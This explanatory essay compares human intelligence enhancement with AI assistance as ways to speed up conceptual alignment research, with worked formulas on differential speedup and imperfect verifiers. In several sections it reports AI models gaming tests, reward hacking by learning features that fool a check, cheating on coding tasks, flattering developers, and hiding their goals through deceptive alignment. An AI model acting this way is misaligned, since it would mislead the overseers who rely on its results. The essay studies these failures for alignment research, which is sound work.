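# Human intelligence enhancement and AI assistance compared as ways to speed up conceptual alignment research

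## What are the two ways of speeding up alignment research, and what makes some of it conceptual?

AI alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers, or humanity at large, intend. Capabilities research is work on making them more capable or cheaper to run. The same few companies do much of both, though not at the same pace. According to *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), AI models have become better aligned as they have grown more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes that come with their new abilities.

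AI assistance and human intelligence enhancement have both drawn support as ways to speed up alignment research. AI assistance means using AI systems to do or support the research, from single queries to autonomous agents. Human intelligence enhancement, which many sources call human intelligence amplification, means raising people's cognitive ability by biological or other technical means. Conceptual alignment research is the part that people can judge only by thinking and arguing. Some researchers think AI assistance mostly speeds up work whose results people can check quickly, while more intelligent people would also do better at conceptual research.

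### One task from each field

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives an example of each kind of work. Whenever Anthropic releases a new model in its Claude family, staff give it code that trains a small AI model and ask it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. The running time and the checks determine whether one version is better than another. Faster training code lets a company train more models for the same money, so this is a small-scale example of capabilities research.

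The alignment example starts from a worry about supervision. People may one day have to train AI systems whose answers they cannot grade. To study the problem ahead of time, researchers let a weaker AI model stand in for the human supervisor and train a stronger model under its guidance. The score has a floor, which is how well the weak supervisor does on its own, and a ceiling, which is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. A training method earns the share of that gap which it recovers:

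share recovered = (score reached − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A method that scores 75 when the floor is 60 and the ceiling is 90 has recovered half the gap. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents proposed hypotheses and designed experiments for this problem, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule.

Both examples are checkable tasks, meaning that someone can test the result with little effort, time or error. In the alignment example, however, the score does not show whether a method that works between two present-day models would also work between people and a far more capable system. Even among present-day models, Anthropic found that the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to production scale.

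### AI assistance and human intelligence enhancement

AI assistance has changed form several times in a few years. Anthropic's staff wrote their code and documents by hand until 2023, then began copying short snippets from chatbots. From 2025 they used coding agents, AI systems that write and edit files on their own. Agents now also run the code and delegate hours of work to other agents. Anthropic reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in choosing the goal. AI assistance therefore ranges from a researcher asking a chatbot to criticise a draft to a group of agents running a whole project while a person reads the results.

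Human intelligence enhancement would change the researchers rather than their tools. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, presents it as a way for people to solve alignment themselves, since humans already share basic motivations and can usually follow one another's reasoning. Supporters differ on how much enhancement they have in mind. The page describes going one or two steps beyond Einstein, while Benson-Tilsen (2024), in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, sets the goal at many people seven standard deviations above average in cognitive ability. That would be an IQ of 205 on the usual scale (mean 100, standard deviation 15), a level he estimates one person in 10^12 reaches.

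Four methods of enhancing human intelligence come up most often. In embryo selection, parents conceive several embryos by in vitro fertilisation and choose among them using a polygenic score, a sum over many genetic variants, each weighted by its measured association with a trait. Germline editing changes the DNA of an embryo, or of the cells that give rise to one, so that the child carries the changes in every cell. Adult gene editing would make similar changes in the brain cells of a living adult. Brain interfaces would use implanted electrodes to read and write neural signals, linking a brain to a computer, to another brain, or to distant parts of itself. Some writers add whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a scanned human brain. The methods differ greatly in how soon they could produce a working researcher, because a child born through embryo selection or germline editing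 must first grow up.

### Carlsmith's three kinds of research

Whether either aid suits a piece of research may depend on how people judge its quality. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research into three kinds on this basis in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*

He calls one kind "number go up", where the main question is whether some crisp measurement improved. His standard example is cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. Capabilities research includes a lot of this work. *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) describes a small demonstration from March 2026 by Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently. Karpathy let an AI agent modify the training code of a small language model, with a single metric to improve and a fixed time limit for each experiment. In two days the agent ran 700 experiments and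 found 20 changes that shortened training. Those changes made training a somewhat larger model 11% faster.

Alignment research can take this form too. Developers can measure how often a model flatters its users or games a test, and try to reduce the rate. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), automated researchers worked on ten such failures, measuring progress with public benchmarks and automated auditing tools. According to the paper, its results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, and the measurements only approximate misbehaviour after release.

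Carlsmith's next kind is normal science, the everyday practice of fields such as biology and physics. Its evaluators ask whether an experiment was well conducted, whether the interpretation fits the other data and what to try next. These questions are fuzzier than a score, yet experts in such fields have often reached agreement. Carlsmith credits this to formal methods, above all the checking of mathematical proofs, and to empirical feedback loops, in which researchers try something, learn whether it worked and try again. Short, reliable loops let them discard a wrong idea before they have built much on it. He notes that fields struggle where these two supports are weak, as when economists cannot run controlled experiments.

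Capabilities researchers do normal science when they investigate why a training run keeps crashing or why a model scores poorly on a benchmark. As an example from alignment, Carlsmith points to work by Betley and colleagues, who trained language models to write insecure code and found that the models became misaligned in other ways too. Anyone with access to a suitable model can repeat or vary the experiment. Carlsmith also counts most empirical alignment research as normal science. By this he means alignment work that people judge by experiments on existing AI systems, and he cites Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* as a typical list of such work. This research has an advantage over biology because experiments run at computer speed and researchers can inspect a model's internals as well as its behaviour.

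That leaves conceptual research, where evaluators must judge without strong experimental feedback or formal proof. They rely on thought and argument, and no later result corrects them. Carlsmith's central examples are philosophy and futurism, along with some political debate. He thinks people have made progress in these areas, though with much more lasting disagreement than in the sciences.

His alignment examples include the 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues to have AI systems debate each other so that a human judge can spot the flaws in their arguments, and Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 analysis of how training might produce a model that pursues a goal of its own. He also lists Garrabrant and colleagues' attempt to formalise reasoning under logical uncertainty, for instance about a mathematical claim not yet proved or refuted. This last example shows that the help from formal methods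 can be narrow, since a mathematician can check the theorems but whether the definitions capture good reasoning remains open to argument.

Another conceptual task arises each time a company decides whether a system is safe to release. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, contrast this with capabilities research, where developers train a model, test it on a benchmark, change the training and repeat. For alignment, the decisive observation would be a deployed system doing serious harm. Researchers can't safely wait for that, so they rely on proxies, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and must judge what the results imply and how far the pieces of evidence depend on one another. For example, if three tests each miss a dangerous model 10% of the time, all three will miss it once in a thousand cases if their errors are independent,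 but once in ten if they always fail on the same cases. The test results alone may not show which is true.

Capabilities research has less work of this kind, and Carlsmith names no leading example. The closest thing in his essay is an overall plan for building artificial general intelligence, an AI system about as capable as people across most tasks. Such a plan depends on assumptions about how AI abilities develop, and it may take years to find out whether those assumptions were right.

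| Kind of research | How people judge a result | Capabilities example | Alignment example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number go up | Did the measurement improve? | Shortening the training time of a small model | Lowering the rate at which a model games tests |
| Normal science | Does the interpretation fit the experiments or proofs? | Finding out why a model scores poorly on a benchmark | Testing how training on insecure code changes a model's behaviour |
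| Conceptual research | Does it survive thought and argument? | An overall plan for building general AI | A threat model, or the overall argument that a future system is safe |

Alignment research thus falls into all three rows, so a general claim that AI can or cannot do it is not very informative. The boundaries between the rows are also gradual. Bowkis and colleagues use a continuous scale from crisp tasks, on which experts reliably agree about correct answers, to fuzzy tasks, on which reasonable experts may differ. A normal scientist also does plenty of conceptual thinking, for example when asking whether an instrument measures what it should.

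Carlsmith uses "conceptual" to describe how research is evaluated, not the skill it demands. Einstein's theory of relativity was a major conceptual advance, but it does not count as conceptual research in this sense because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions. The Transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, is a similar example from capabilities research. It required a new idea, but benchmarks could show whether the idea worked.

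A question belongs to conceptual alignment research only as long as no experiment or proof can settle it before people need the answer, so its classification can also change over time. Discussions of deceptive alignment, in which an AI system hides its real goals from its developers, were once almost purely theoretical, but researchers can now test some of the hypotheses on actual models.

People often describe alignment as preparadigmatic, which is different from being conceptual. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn used "paradigm" for the shared concepts and model solutions that let a scientific community agree on what counts as a good problem and a good answer. In a preparadigmatic field, researchers do not yet agree on the basic concepts, questions and standards of success. According to *Pre-paradigmatic*, alignment researchers broadly agree on which phenomena need explaining, but have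 no common set of theories and methods for explaining them.

Researchers also disagree about what "alignment" means. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish three ideals. An AI system may count as aligned because it reliably does the tasks people give it, because its use does not worsen harmful social trends, or because it does not pursue undesirable goals of its own. These ideals can conflict. For example, someone worried about misinformation will welcome a method that stops models from inventing facts, while someone worried about an AI takeover may object that it makes a potentially dangerous system more competent.

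A field can be preparadigmatic, without an agreed framework, and still have plenty of experiments, as research on electricity did in the early eighteenth century, one of Kuhn's examples. Some parts of alignment research lack both an agreed framework and a test that could decide between the candidate frameworks.

### Speedup and differential speedup

To compare two aids, it helps to have a number for what each does to a field. The speedup S of a field is how many times faster the field progresses with an aid than without it:

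S = progress per year with the aid / progress per year without it

An S of 3 means that a year's work yields what would otherwise take three years. The differential speedup D compares two fields that have the same aid:

D = S of conceptual alignment research / S of capabilities research

If an aid makes conceptual alignment research 1.5 times as fast and capabilities research 4 times as fast, then D = 1.5 / 4 ≈ 0.38. A value above 1 means the aid speeds up alignment research more than capabilities research.

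The ratio matters because alignment research has to finish before capabilities research produces a dangerous system. In Carlsmith's most worrying scenarios, AI labour massively accelerates capabilities research while the work of making the resulting systems safe is still limited by a small number of slow humans. Suppose, for illustration, that the conceptual work needed for safety would take 8 years at today's pace, and that capabilities research would take 10 years to reach a system dangerous enough to require it. Without any aid, alignment finishes two years early. With the aid just described, the alignment work takes 8 / 1.5 ≈ 5.3 years and the dangerous system arrives after 10 / 4 = 2.5 years, so alignment finishes almost three years late even though it has become faster.

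More generally, if the alignment work needs A years at today's pace and capabilities research needs K years, alignment finishes first when A / S(alignment) is smaller than K / S(capabilities), which is equivalent to D > A / K. In the example A / K is 0.8, so alignment would still finish first with an aid whose D is slightly below 1. If the alignment work needed 15 years and capabilities research 10, alignment would finish first only with an aid whose D is above 1.5. An aid that speeds up both fields equally never changes which finishes first, but it does shorten the first one's lead in calendar time.

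D quantifies an older idea. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed hastening technologies that reduce risk and delaying those that increase it, and *Differential progress* extends the proposal from technology to progress of every kind. D leaves out that neither field has a sharp finish line, and that capabilities research sometimes helps alignment by producing systems on which researchers can test ideas they could previously only argue about. The calculation also assumes that an aid starts working in both fields today and keeps a constant strength. This assumption fits human intelligence enhancement poorly, because the benefits would begin only when the enhanced researchers start work.

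## What is the argument that smarter humans would help where AI does not?

The idea that more intelligent people could solve alignment began with doubt about whether people at today's level of ability could build a safe superintelligence at all. It is older than useful AI assistance, so the contrast with AI tools came later.

### How the argument developed

An early version of this argument is Wei Dai's *Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies* (2011), a post on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the early debate about AI risk. One strategy was to start building a "friendly" superintelligence, meaning one that reliably acted in humanity's interest, before anybody built an "unfriendly" one. Dai doubted that this would work. He thought humans were just barely intelligent enough to build an unfriendly superintelligence, and that it would be surprising if a friendly one required no more intelligence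 than that. If it took ten people with an IQ of 200, for example, there would be little point in trying before such people existed.

Dai preferred to invest in cloning or embryo selection to produce more people at the level of the mathematician John von Neumann (which he put at an IQ of 180 or more), and to try to delay all significant AI projects until those people had grown up. He also suggested that as builders become more intelligent, the risk of accidentally building an unfriendly system first rises and then falls. Presumably builders of low ability cannot make a superintelligence at all, and extremely able ones avoid the fatal mistakes. He offered all this as intuition, since he knew of no good formal tools for such questions.

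The comments under the post contain most of the objections that people still raise. One commenter pointed out that people build things with accumulated knowledge as well as intelligence, so a less able civilisation might get to the same place later. Dai's argument therefore depends on a deadline, and a reply suggested a hundred years at most. Another commenter asked for evidence that researchers of von Neumann's ability would find the gap between friendly and unfriendly AI much smaller, by which the commenter meant that these researchers would at least double the probability that general AI, if built, turns out friendly. The reply contained no such evidence, only the expectation that such people would notice if the attempt was too dangerous and look for a less direct route.

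Another comment quotes an older essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who then favoured working on friendly AI directly. He would have been glad to see enhanced humans do it first, but he worried that waiting for them could be fatal if AI proved easier to develop. Yudkowsky has since moved much closer to Dai's view. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, on the website of his book with Soares, describes enhancement as one of the most hopeful strategies available.

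In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon named the goal of "differential intellectual progress". *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive Sum Project* quotes them as wanting work on the scientific, philosophical and technological problems of AI safety to outpace work on AI capability. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considered whether cognitive enhancement would serve that goal. Enhancement would speed up both AI development and work on the control problem, which is how to keep a superintelligence from acting against human interests. He tentatively concluded that enhancement was still desirable. He argued that trial and error plays a small role in the control problem and probably a large one in building AI, so high ability should matter more for control. He also argued that seeing why the control problem deserves priority takes foresight, so a more able society would be more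 likely to work on it.

Dai mainly compared enhancement with direct work on friendly AI by people at today's level of ability, and Bostrom mainly compared it with a longer preparation at that level. AI assistance became a serious third option once language models could do parts of a researcher's job. People can direct these systems fairly well at tasks with a clear score, such as making a small model train faster, but they know much less about how to direct them at good philosophy. The argument's claim about AI's limits is based on this difference.

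### The premises

In its current form the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI assistance speeds up research most on checkable tasks.
2. Capabilities research consists mostly of checkable tasks.
3. Conceptual alignment research does not.
4. Higher intelligence makes researchers better in every field, by roughly the same factor.
5. Therefore human intelligence enhancement has a higher differential speedup D than AI assistance.

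The premises about AI imply a D below 1, as a small model shows. Suppose that a fraction f of the work in a field consists of checkable tasks, that AI assistance makes those tasks k times as fast, and that it leaves the rest of the work unchanged. The speedup of the field is then

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / k)

If checkable tasks make up 80% of capabilities research and AI makes them 10 times as fast, then S = 1 / (0.2 + 0.08) ≈ 3.57. Conceptual alignment research also includes some checkable tasks, such as finding relevant papers or checking a line of algebra. If these make up 30% of the work, then S = 1 / (0.7 + 0.03) ≈ 1.37, and D = 1.37 / 3.57 ≈ 0.38. The percentages are invented, but D stays below 1 whenever capabilities research has the larger checkable share and k is the same in both fields.

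The conclusion depends on the words "by roughly the same factor" in the premise about intelligence. If enhancement improved every field but made conceptual alignment research only 1.1 times as fast and capabilities research 4 times as fast, its D would be about 0.28, lower than that of AI assistance in the example. The argument therefore requires intelligent people to do better at philosophy by a margin comparable to their advantage in engineering, not just to do better at it.

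The claim that AI helps less when results are hard to check can be tested by comparing tasks of similar length and difficulty that differ in how easily someone can check the result. Otherwise, a poor result in philosophy might only reflect longer tasks or scarcer training data. If AI does help less on hard-to-check tasks, the likely reason is that developers train AI systems on tasks they can score.

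Surveying how capabilities researchers spend their time would not settle the matter, because the model treats all work as interchangeable. If progress depends on occasional new ideas that don't come from benchmarks, the 20% of work that AI leaves unchanged could matter more than its share. If progress depends mainly on computing power, k may be well below what the agents' speed alone would imply.

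Conceptual alignment research is hard to check by definition, so the open question is how much of alignment it makes up. Someone who expects experiments on existing models to settle most questions in time can accept every premise of the argument and still find its conclusion unimportant. A record of which disputed questions experiments have settled, and how soon, would be evidence on this point.

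The premise about intelligence is the hardest to test. Psychologists can compare test scores with grades, patents or scientific publications, but philosophy has no agreed answers to check them against. A question is conceptual because it lacks feedback, and that also makes it hard to tell whether more intelligent people answer it better. The data also come almost entirely from people far below the level of intelligence that Dai and Benson-Tilsen have in mind.

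### Problems that allow only one try

Benson-Tilsen's *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) (HIA is human intelligence amplification and X-risk is existential risk) starts from the observation that good outcomes are narrow targets. Anyone with a knife can cut into a patient, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do afterwards. Likewise, it is easier to pile up nuclear material until it melts down than to build a reactor that produces usable energy. He thinks a beneficial AI system similarly requires many more good ideas than a destructive one.

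Some of the hard targets also allow only one attempt. If the first sufficiently powerful AI system is misaligned and kills everyone, nobody learns from the mistake. People who are only trying to make AI more powerful can fail, see that they failed and try again. Benson-Tilsen writes that you cannot "let reality do your thinking for you" when the test is lethal, so researchers have to rely on theory and foresight where they would otherwise use experiments. He infers that more brainpower would raise the chance of very good outcomes more than the chance of very bad ones.

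Suppose that enhancement raises the chance that any one design works from 10% to 30%, in both capabilities and alignment research. Capabilities researchers can keep trying, so the average number of attempts they need falls from 1 / 0.1 = 10 to 1 / 0.3 ≈ 3.3. They reach their goal, and the danger that comes with it, about three times as fast, but they would have reached it anyway. If alignment researchers get a single attempt, their chance of averting that danger rises from 10% to 30%. Without enhancement, they could not have made up the difference by trying again.

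The first-try premise is therefore partly about how likely people are to be right on their one attempt, which D leaves out because it compares only speeds. Someone could accept Benson-Tilsen's reasoning and still believe that enhancement speeds up the two fields equally.

The strength of the premise depends on how much researchers can learn before the decisive attempt. They can test and correct AI systems that are too weak to overpower anyone. If the lessons carry over to stronger systems, researchers get many tries at most of the problem and only one at the rest. But the earlier tests are much less useful if AI systems' behaviour changes sharply once they could win a conflict with humanity. Evidence for the premise would have to show that methods that work on weaker systems often fail on much stronger ones, and that very able people get untested designs right more often than others do.

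*Why would making humans smarter help?*, also from the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that enhanced researchers would only have to be smart enough to work out how to build an aligned superintelligence on the first try. They would not have to become superintelligent themselves, so they would avoid the problem of keeping their own minds and motives stable through such a change.

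### Three claims about enhancement

Supporters of enhancement often switch between three claims. The first is that enhancement has a higher D than AI assistance. The second is that its D is above 1, meaning it speeds up conceptual alignment research more than capabilities research. The third and most ambitious is that it lowers the overall risk from AI. The table applies the first two claims to four invented cases, using the D of 0.38 calculated above for AI assistance.

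| Speedup of conceptual alignment research from enhancement | Speedup of capabilities research from enhancement | D | Higher than AI assistance? | Above 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 4 | 0.28 | No | No |
| 1.5 | 2 | 0.75 | Yes | No |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | Yes | No |
| 3 | 2 | 1.5 | Yes | Yes |

The four premises lead to the row where both speedups are 2. If enhancement speeds up every field by the same factor, D is exactly 1. That is better than an aid that favours capabilities research, but it gives alignment no relative advantage. It also would not offset the advantage that AI assistance gives capabilities research. If the speedups of the two aids multiply, a society that uses both has a combined D of 0.38 × 1 = 0.38, and enhancement would need a D of about 2.6 to bring it back to 1.

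Bostrom makes the point with an imaginary "universal accelerator" that speeds up everything, so that the same events happen in the same order, only faster. Enhancement with a D of 1 would speed up the two research fields equally but not the rest of the world. In the earlier example, where a dangerous system is 10 years away, an aid that doubled the speed of both fields would bring that system forward to year 5. An international agreement that takes 6 years to negotiate would then arrive after the system instead of before it.

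D can be above 1 only if there is some asymmetry between the fields. One possible asymmetry is Bostrom's suggestion that the control problem depends more on extreme ability, which would be supported by evidence that the most able people's advantage grows as feedback becomes scarcer. Another possibility is Dai's threshold, a level of ability below which alignment is out of reach.

The asymmetry could also come from where enhanced researchers choose to work. Suppose that 2,000 people work on capabilities and 100 on conceptual alignment, that progress is proportional to total effort, and that each enhanced researcher counts as five ordinary ones. If 200 enhanced researchers join capabilities and 10 join alignment, both fields become 1.5 times as fast and D is 1. If 30 of the 210 choose alignment instead, that field becomes 2.5 times as fast and capabilities research 1.45 times, so D is about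 1.7. If only 2 do, D falls to about 0.72. Because the alignment field is much smaller, the career choices of a few dozen people could matter more than any difference in how much intelligence helps with each kind of work.

Bostrom hoped that more able people would see the importance of the control problem. Commenters on Dai's post were less confident, and one remarked that motivating enhanced people to reduce AI risk would itself be an alignment problem. Benson-Tilsen's *HIA and X-risk part 2*, which collects reasons why enhancement might do harm, adds that AI research may attract intelligent people because it is technical and ambitious, and because AI companies can offer money and status. Surveys of what the most able students now choose to work on would give some evidence of what enhanced people would choose, though they might grow up with different options.

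### Would enhancement lower the overall risk?

The claim about overall risk does not follow from D, and it can be true even when D is 1 or lower. Bostrom distinguishes how much progress people have made on the control problem when superintelligence arrives from how skilled the people are who then have to apply it. Equal acceleration leaves that progress unchanged but improves the skill, since the people carrying out the plans and improvising what is missing would be more able.

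Bostrom also separates state risks, which grow with the time humanity spends in a dangerous condition, from step risks, which come with a single transition. Moving faster reduces only the state risks. If the chance of an unrelated catastrophe, such as a nuclear war that ends civilisation, were 0.1% a year, shortening the wait for superintelligence from 10 years to 5 would cut that risk from about 1% to 0.5%. The risk of the transition itself depends mainly on preparation, and Bostrom compares it to a minefield, which is no safer to cross at twice the speed. He considers present state risks fairly low, so he gives more weight to the quality of preparation than to speed.

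Benson-Tilsen defends the claim about overall risk with the reversal test, from Bostrom's work on enhancing human intelligence. Under this test, people who oppose changing a quantity in one direction must either favor changing it in the other or explain why its present value is best. Benson-Tilsen thinks that making people less intelligent would not reduce existential risk, and he finds it implausible that today's level of intelligence is the best possible. He infers that higher intelligence would probably lower the risk, though he notes that this is not a proof.

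The argument is weakest in its answer to the opening question. Someone who thinks that AI is the main danger, and that able people bring it closer, could say that a less intelligent humanity would be safer for a while. Dai's picture even suggests this. If humans are only just intelligent enough to build an unfriendly superintelligence, a slightly less able species might not manage it within a century. On his inverted U, risk is lowest well to either side of the peak, so whether a modest increase in ability raises or lowers the risk depends on where people are now.

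The test also compares whole populations at different levels of intelligence, but enhancement would reach people gradually, starting with a small group in a world whose institutions had not changed. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen worries that during this period enhancement might speed up AI research more than the efforts to restrain it, because regulation may depend less on difficult ideas than on legwork, negotiation and the time people need to take a danger seriously. He also considers that alignment might lag behind capabilities regardless, because anyone building a powerful aligned system has to make the capabilities advances too. The Oxford Martin School's *Too Smart for Our Own Good* describes a broader objection from the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, who argue that cognitive enhancement would accelerate science in general and so make it easier for malicious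 people to build weapons of mass destruction.

Supporters reply that enhancement could also reduce risk without any progress on alignment. More intelligent people might negotiate better treaties, or cure diseases fast enough to weaken the case for building superintelligence. Benson-Tilsen thinks that more able leaders of AI companies would also be more likely to see that they were building something lethal, though he concedes that very intelligent people can talk themselves into false beliefs. Some critics object that many enhanced people would join capabilities research. He answers that a society which steers its ablest members into dangerous work already has a serious problem, and that solving it would also take brainpower. This is a fair answer over the long run, but it doesn't settle whether society would fix that problem before the research did damage.

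Judging the overall effect requires estimating how enhancement would change all these processes, including the ones that have little to do with research. Benson-Tilsen asks whether enhancement would still lower the risk if it were open to everyone. The estimate would be easier if he assumed that only well-intentioned people would be enhanced, but he rejects that assumption because restricting access seems to him largely infeasible and ethically fraught.

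## Why does AI help most where results can be checked quickly?

Being able to check results helps at two stages. During training, the check provides the signal the AI system learns from. Once people use the system, they can collect many attempts at a problem and use the check to discard the failures. A faulty check does harm at both stages, in different ways.

### How a check becomes a learning signal

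Language models first learn to predict text, most of it written by people. This training doesn't require checking whether an answer is right, and it covers philosophy as well as programming. Carlsmith considers training a model to imitate a top alignment researcher so closely that people could trust its work. He calls it an open question whether this would succeed, partly because such researchers have written a limited amount.

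Developers use reinforcement learning to go beyond imitation. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a reward, and the training algorithm makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely. When an automatic check sets the reward, researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

Suppose a model writes eight answers to a maths problem, and a program compares each with the known solution. Two answers are right and score 1, and the other six score 0. The average is 0.25, so the right answers are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. The algorithm adjusts the model in proportion to these differences. Nobody has to read the answers, so the process can run through thousands of problems. But if all eight answers are wrong, none differs from the average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

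The check can be more complex than a simple comparison. In *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), a program matched maths answers against a reference, ran the code the model had written, and used another language model to judge whether free-form science answers meant the same as the reference. But according to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), rule-based checkers often reject correct answers written in an unexpected form, while language models acting as judges tend to accept wrong ones.

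Let t be the share of right answers that pass a check and w the share of wrong answers that pass. A right answer then earns t on average and a wrong one earns w, so the signal that remains is the difference:

J = t − w

A perfect check has a J of 1. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives that training reduces the share of wrong answers when J is above 0, has no effect on that share when J is 0, and makes the model worse when J is below 0. A check that passes 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones has a J of 0.7, so its signal is weaker than a perfect check's, but the model can still learn plenty from it.

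This tolerance depends on the errors being random. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) contrasts random errors with systematic ones, which depend on some feature of the answer, such as its format or a keyword. A model can learn to produce a feature that fools the check, which researchers call reward hacking, but it cannot learn to trigger random errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives a practical standard that the reward may be imperfect as long as optimising it improves performance on the real task.

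People who judge philosophical arguments probably make many systematic errors. They may favour confident prose, familiar terms or conclusions they already hold. An AI system trained on their verdicts could learn to produce all three without reasoning any better.

### The verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, turned this mechanism into a general claim in 2025. His verifier's law holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, in direct proportion. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

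- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- people or programs can check a solution within seconds;
- they can check many solutions at the same time;
- the result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution;
- it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem by how good they are.

Shortening the running time of a small model's training code has all five properties, while arguing that a future AI system will be safe has almost none. Experts disagree about what would make such an argument convincing, reading it properly may take days, few people are qualified to do so, and their verdicts vary. Experts might still be able to say which of two arguments is better, so ranking is the most promising property on the list for conceptual work.

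Wei argues that these properties maximise how much a neural network learns, because developers can take many training steps that each carry a lot of signal. A task that takes a year to check would give ten signals in a decade. He also points out that people can make tasks easier to check by preparing in advance, for example by writing an answer key for a maths problem or good tests for a programming problem. These examples don't show whether alignment researchers could do similar preparation for conceptual questions.

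His main evidence is that AI systems have solved most proposed benchmarks, and that most benchmarks are easy to verify. This evidence is weaker than it looks because there are few hard-to-check benchmarks for comparison. As he says, a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. The law is also informal. It has no unit for verifiability, and its claim that AI will solve every easily verified task applies only to tasks that are "possible to solve". It is best read as a summary of why training works well on checkable tasks, and the size of the effect still needs to be measured.

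The law doesn't imply that checking is usually easier than producing. Wei notes that fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and that anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but testing it would take years. The forum post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* identifies the question of how easy checking is as the probable root of disagreements with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who, according to the post, thinks that verifying solutions is generally easy. If he is right, people can hand much of alignment research to AI and only check the results. If checking a conceptual argument takes about as much insight as devising it, they would gain little from this.

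### Many attempts and a cheap check

A check is also useful after training. Suppose an AI system has a 5% chance of solving a problem on any one attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. For 100 attempts this is 1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%. A system that nearly always fails becomes one that nearly always succeeds, provided that somebody can tell which answer is the right one.

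Wei describes AlphaEvolve, a Google system that has produced several mathematical and operational innovations, as a clever form of guess-and-check. One problem was to find the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a given size. He notes that the system does not need to do well on other problems, because a single solution to an unsolved problem may be valuable enough. The same applies to a company that wants faster training code.

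With an imperfect check, some of the answers that pass are wrong. The chance that a passed answer is right follows from Bayes' rule:

chance that a passed answer is right = p × t / (p × t + (1 − p) × w)

Of 100 attempts at the problem above, about 5 are right and 95 are wrong. If a check passes 90% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones, then on average 4.5 right answers and 0.95 wrong ones pass, so 83% of the answers that pass are right. If the check passes 20% of wrong answers instead, 19 of them pass along with the same 4.5 right ones, and only 19% of the answers that pass are right.

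| Check | Right answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Signal left for training (J) | Chance that a passed answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 1 | 100% |
| Good | 90% | 1% | 0.89 | 83% |
| Poor | 90% | 20% | 0.70 | 19% |

Replacing the good check with the poor one removes about a fifth of the training signal, but most of the answers that pass are then wrong. Training averages over many answers, so random mistakes largely cancel out. That averaging doesn't help someone who wants to act on a single answer.

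More attempts do not help, because they increase right and wrong answers in the same proportion. Harder problems make this worse. If only one attempt in 200 succeeds, an answer that passes even the good check is right only 31% of the time. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) raises this problem for coding and reasoning tasks, where the checks are unit tests or a language model's judgement and some wrong solutions pass.

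As with the three tests for a dangerous model, repeating the check helps only if the errors are independent. Requiring an answer to pass three independent runs of the poor check brings the figure back up to 83%, but if the check fails on the same answers every time, the figure stays at 19%. Majority votes can even do harm. If a wrong but persuasive argument fools each judge 60% of the time, a majority of eleven judges accepts it about 75% of the time. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) warns of this effect when AI judges share blind spots, and adds that stronger AI systems more often produce wrong answers that pass a fixed check. A check that is good enough for one model may therefore be too weak for a stronger one.

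The time it takes to check an answer matters as well as the accuracy of the check. At a 5% success rate, a researcher needs 20 attempts on average to get one right answer. Checking them takes 20 minutes if a program needs a minute for each, but 20 working days if an expert needs a day for each. Anyone who could have solved the problem in ten days would then have done better to work alone.

Researchers who use AI on conceptual alignment questions also do not know t or w. To measure them, someone would need a collection of arguments already known to be sound or unsound, and no such collection exists for conceptual questions.

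### Hard-to-check judgement in capabilities research

Capabilities research also includes work that is hard to check quickly. Carlsmith points out that it involves research taste, forming hypotheses and deciding which experiments to run first. Models sometimes cheat on the coding tasks that are central to the field. A plan for building general AI could also fail because the AI that helped write it flattered its developers' mistaken views. To the extent that such problems occur, they slow capabilities research too.

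In the earlier example, 20% of capabilities research consisted of tasks that are hard to check. If AI does nothing for those tasks, then by the speedup formula capabilities research can become at most 1 / 0.2 = 5 times as fast, however quickly AI does the rest. For conceptual alignment research, where the hard-to-check share was 70%, the limit is 1 / 0.7 ≈ 1.4 times. The objection therefore lowers the maximum speedup for capabilities research, but alignment would gain an advantage only if the hard-to-check share were larger in capabilities research than in conceptual alignment research.

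Those who think capabilities research is easier to automate reply that its mistakes eventually show up in results. A company with poor research taste ends up with worse models and less revenue, and can then change course. Mistakes in conceptual alignment research may never come to light, or may do so only through a disaster.

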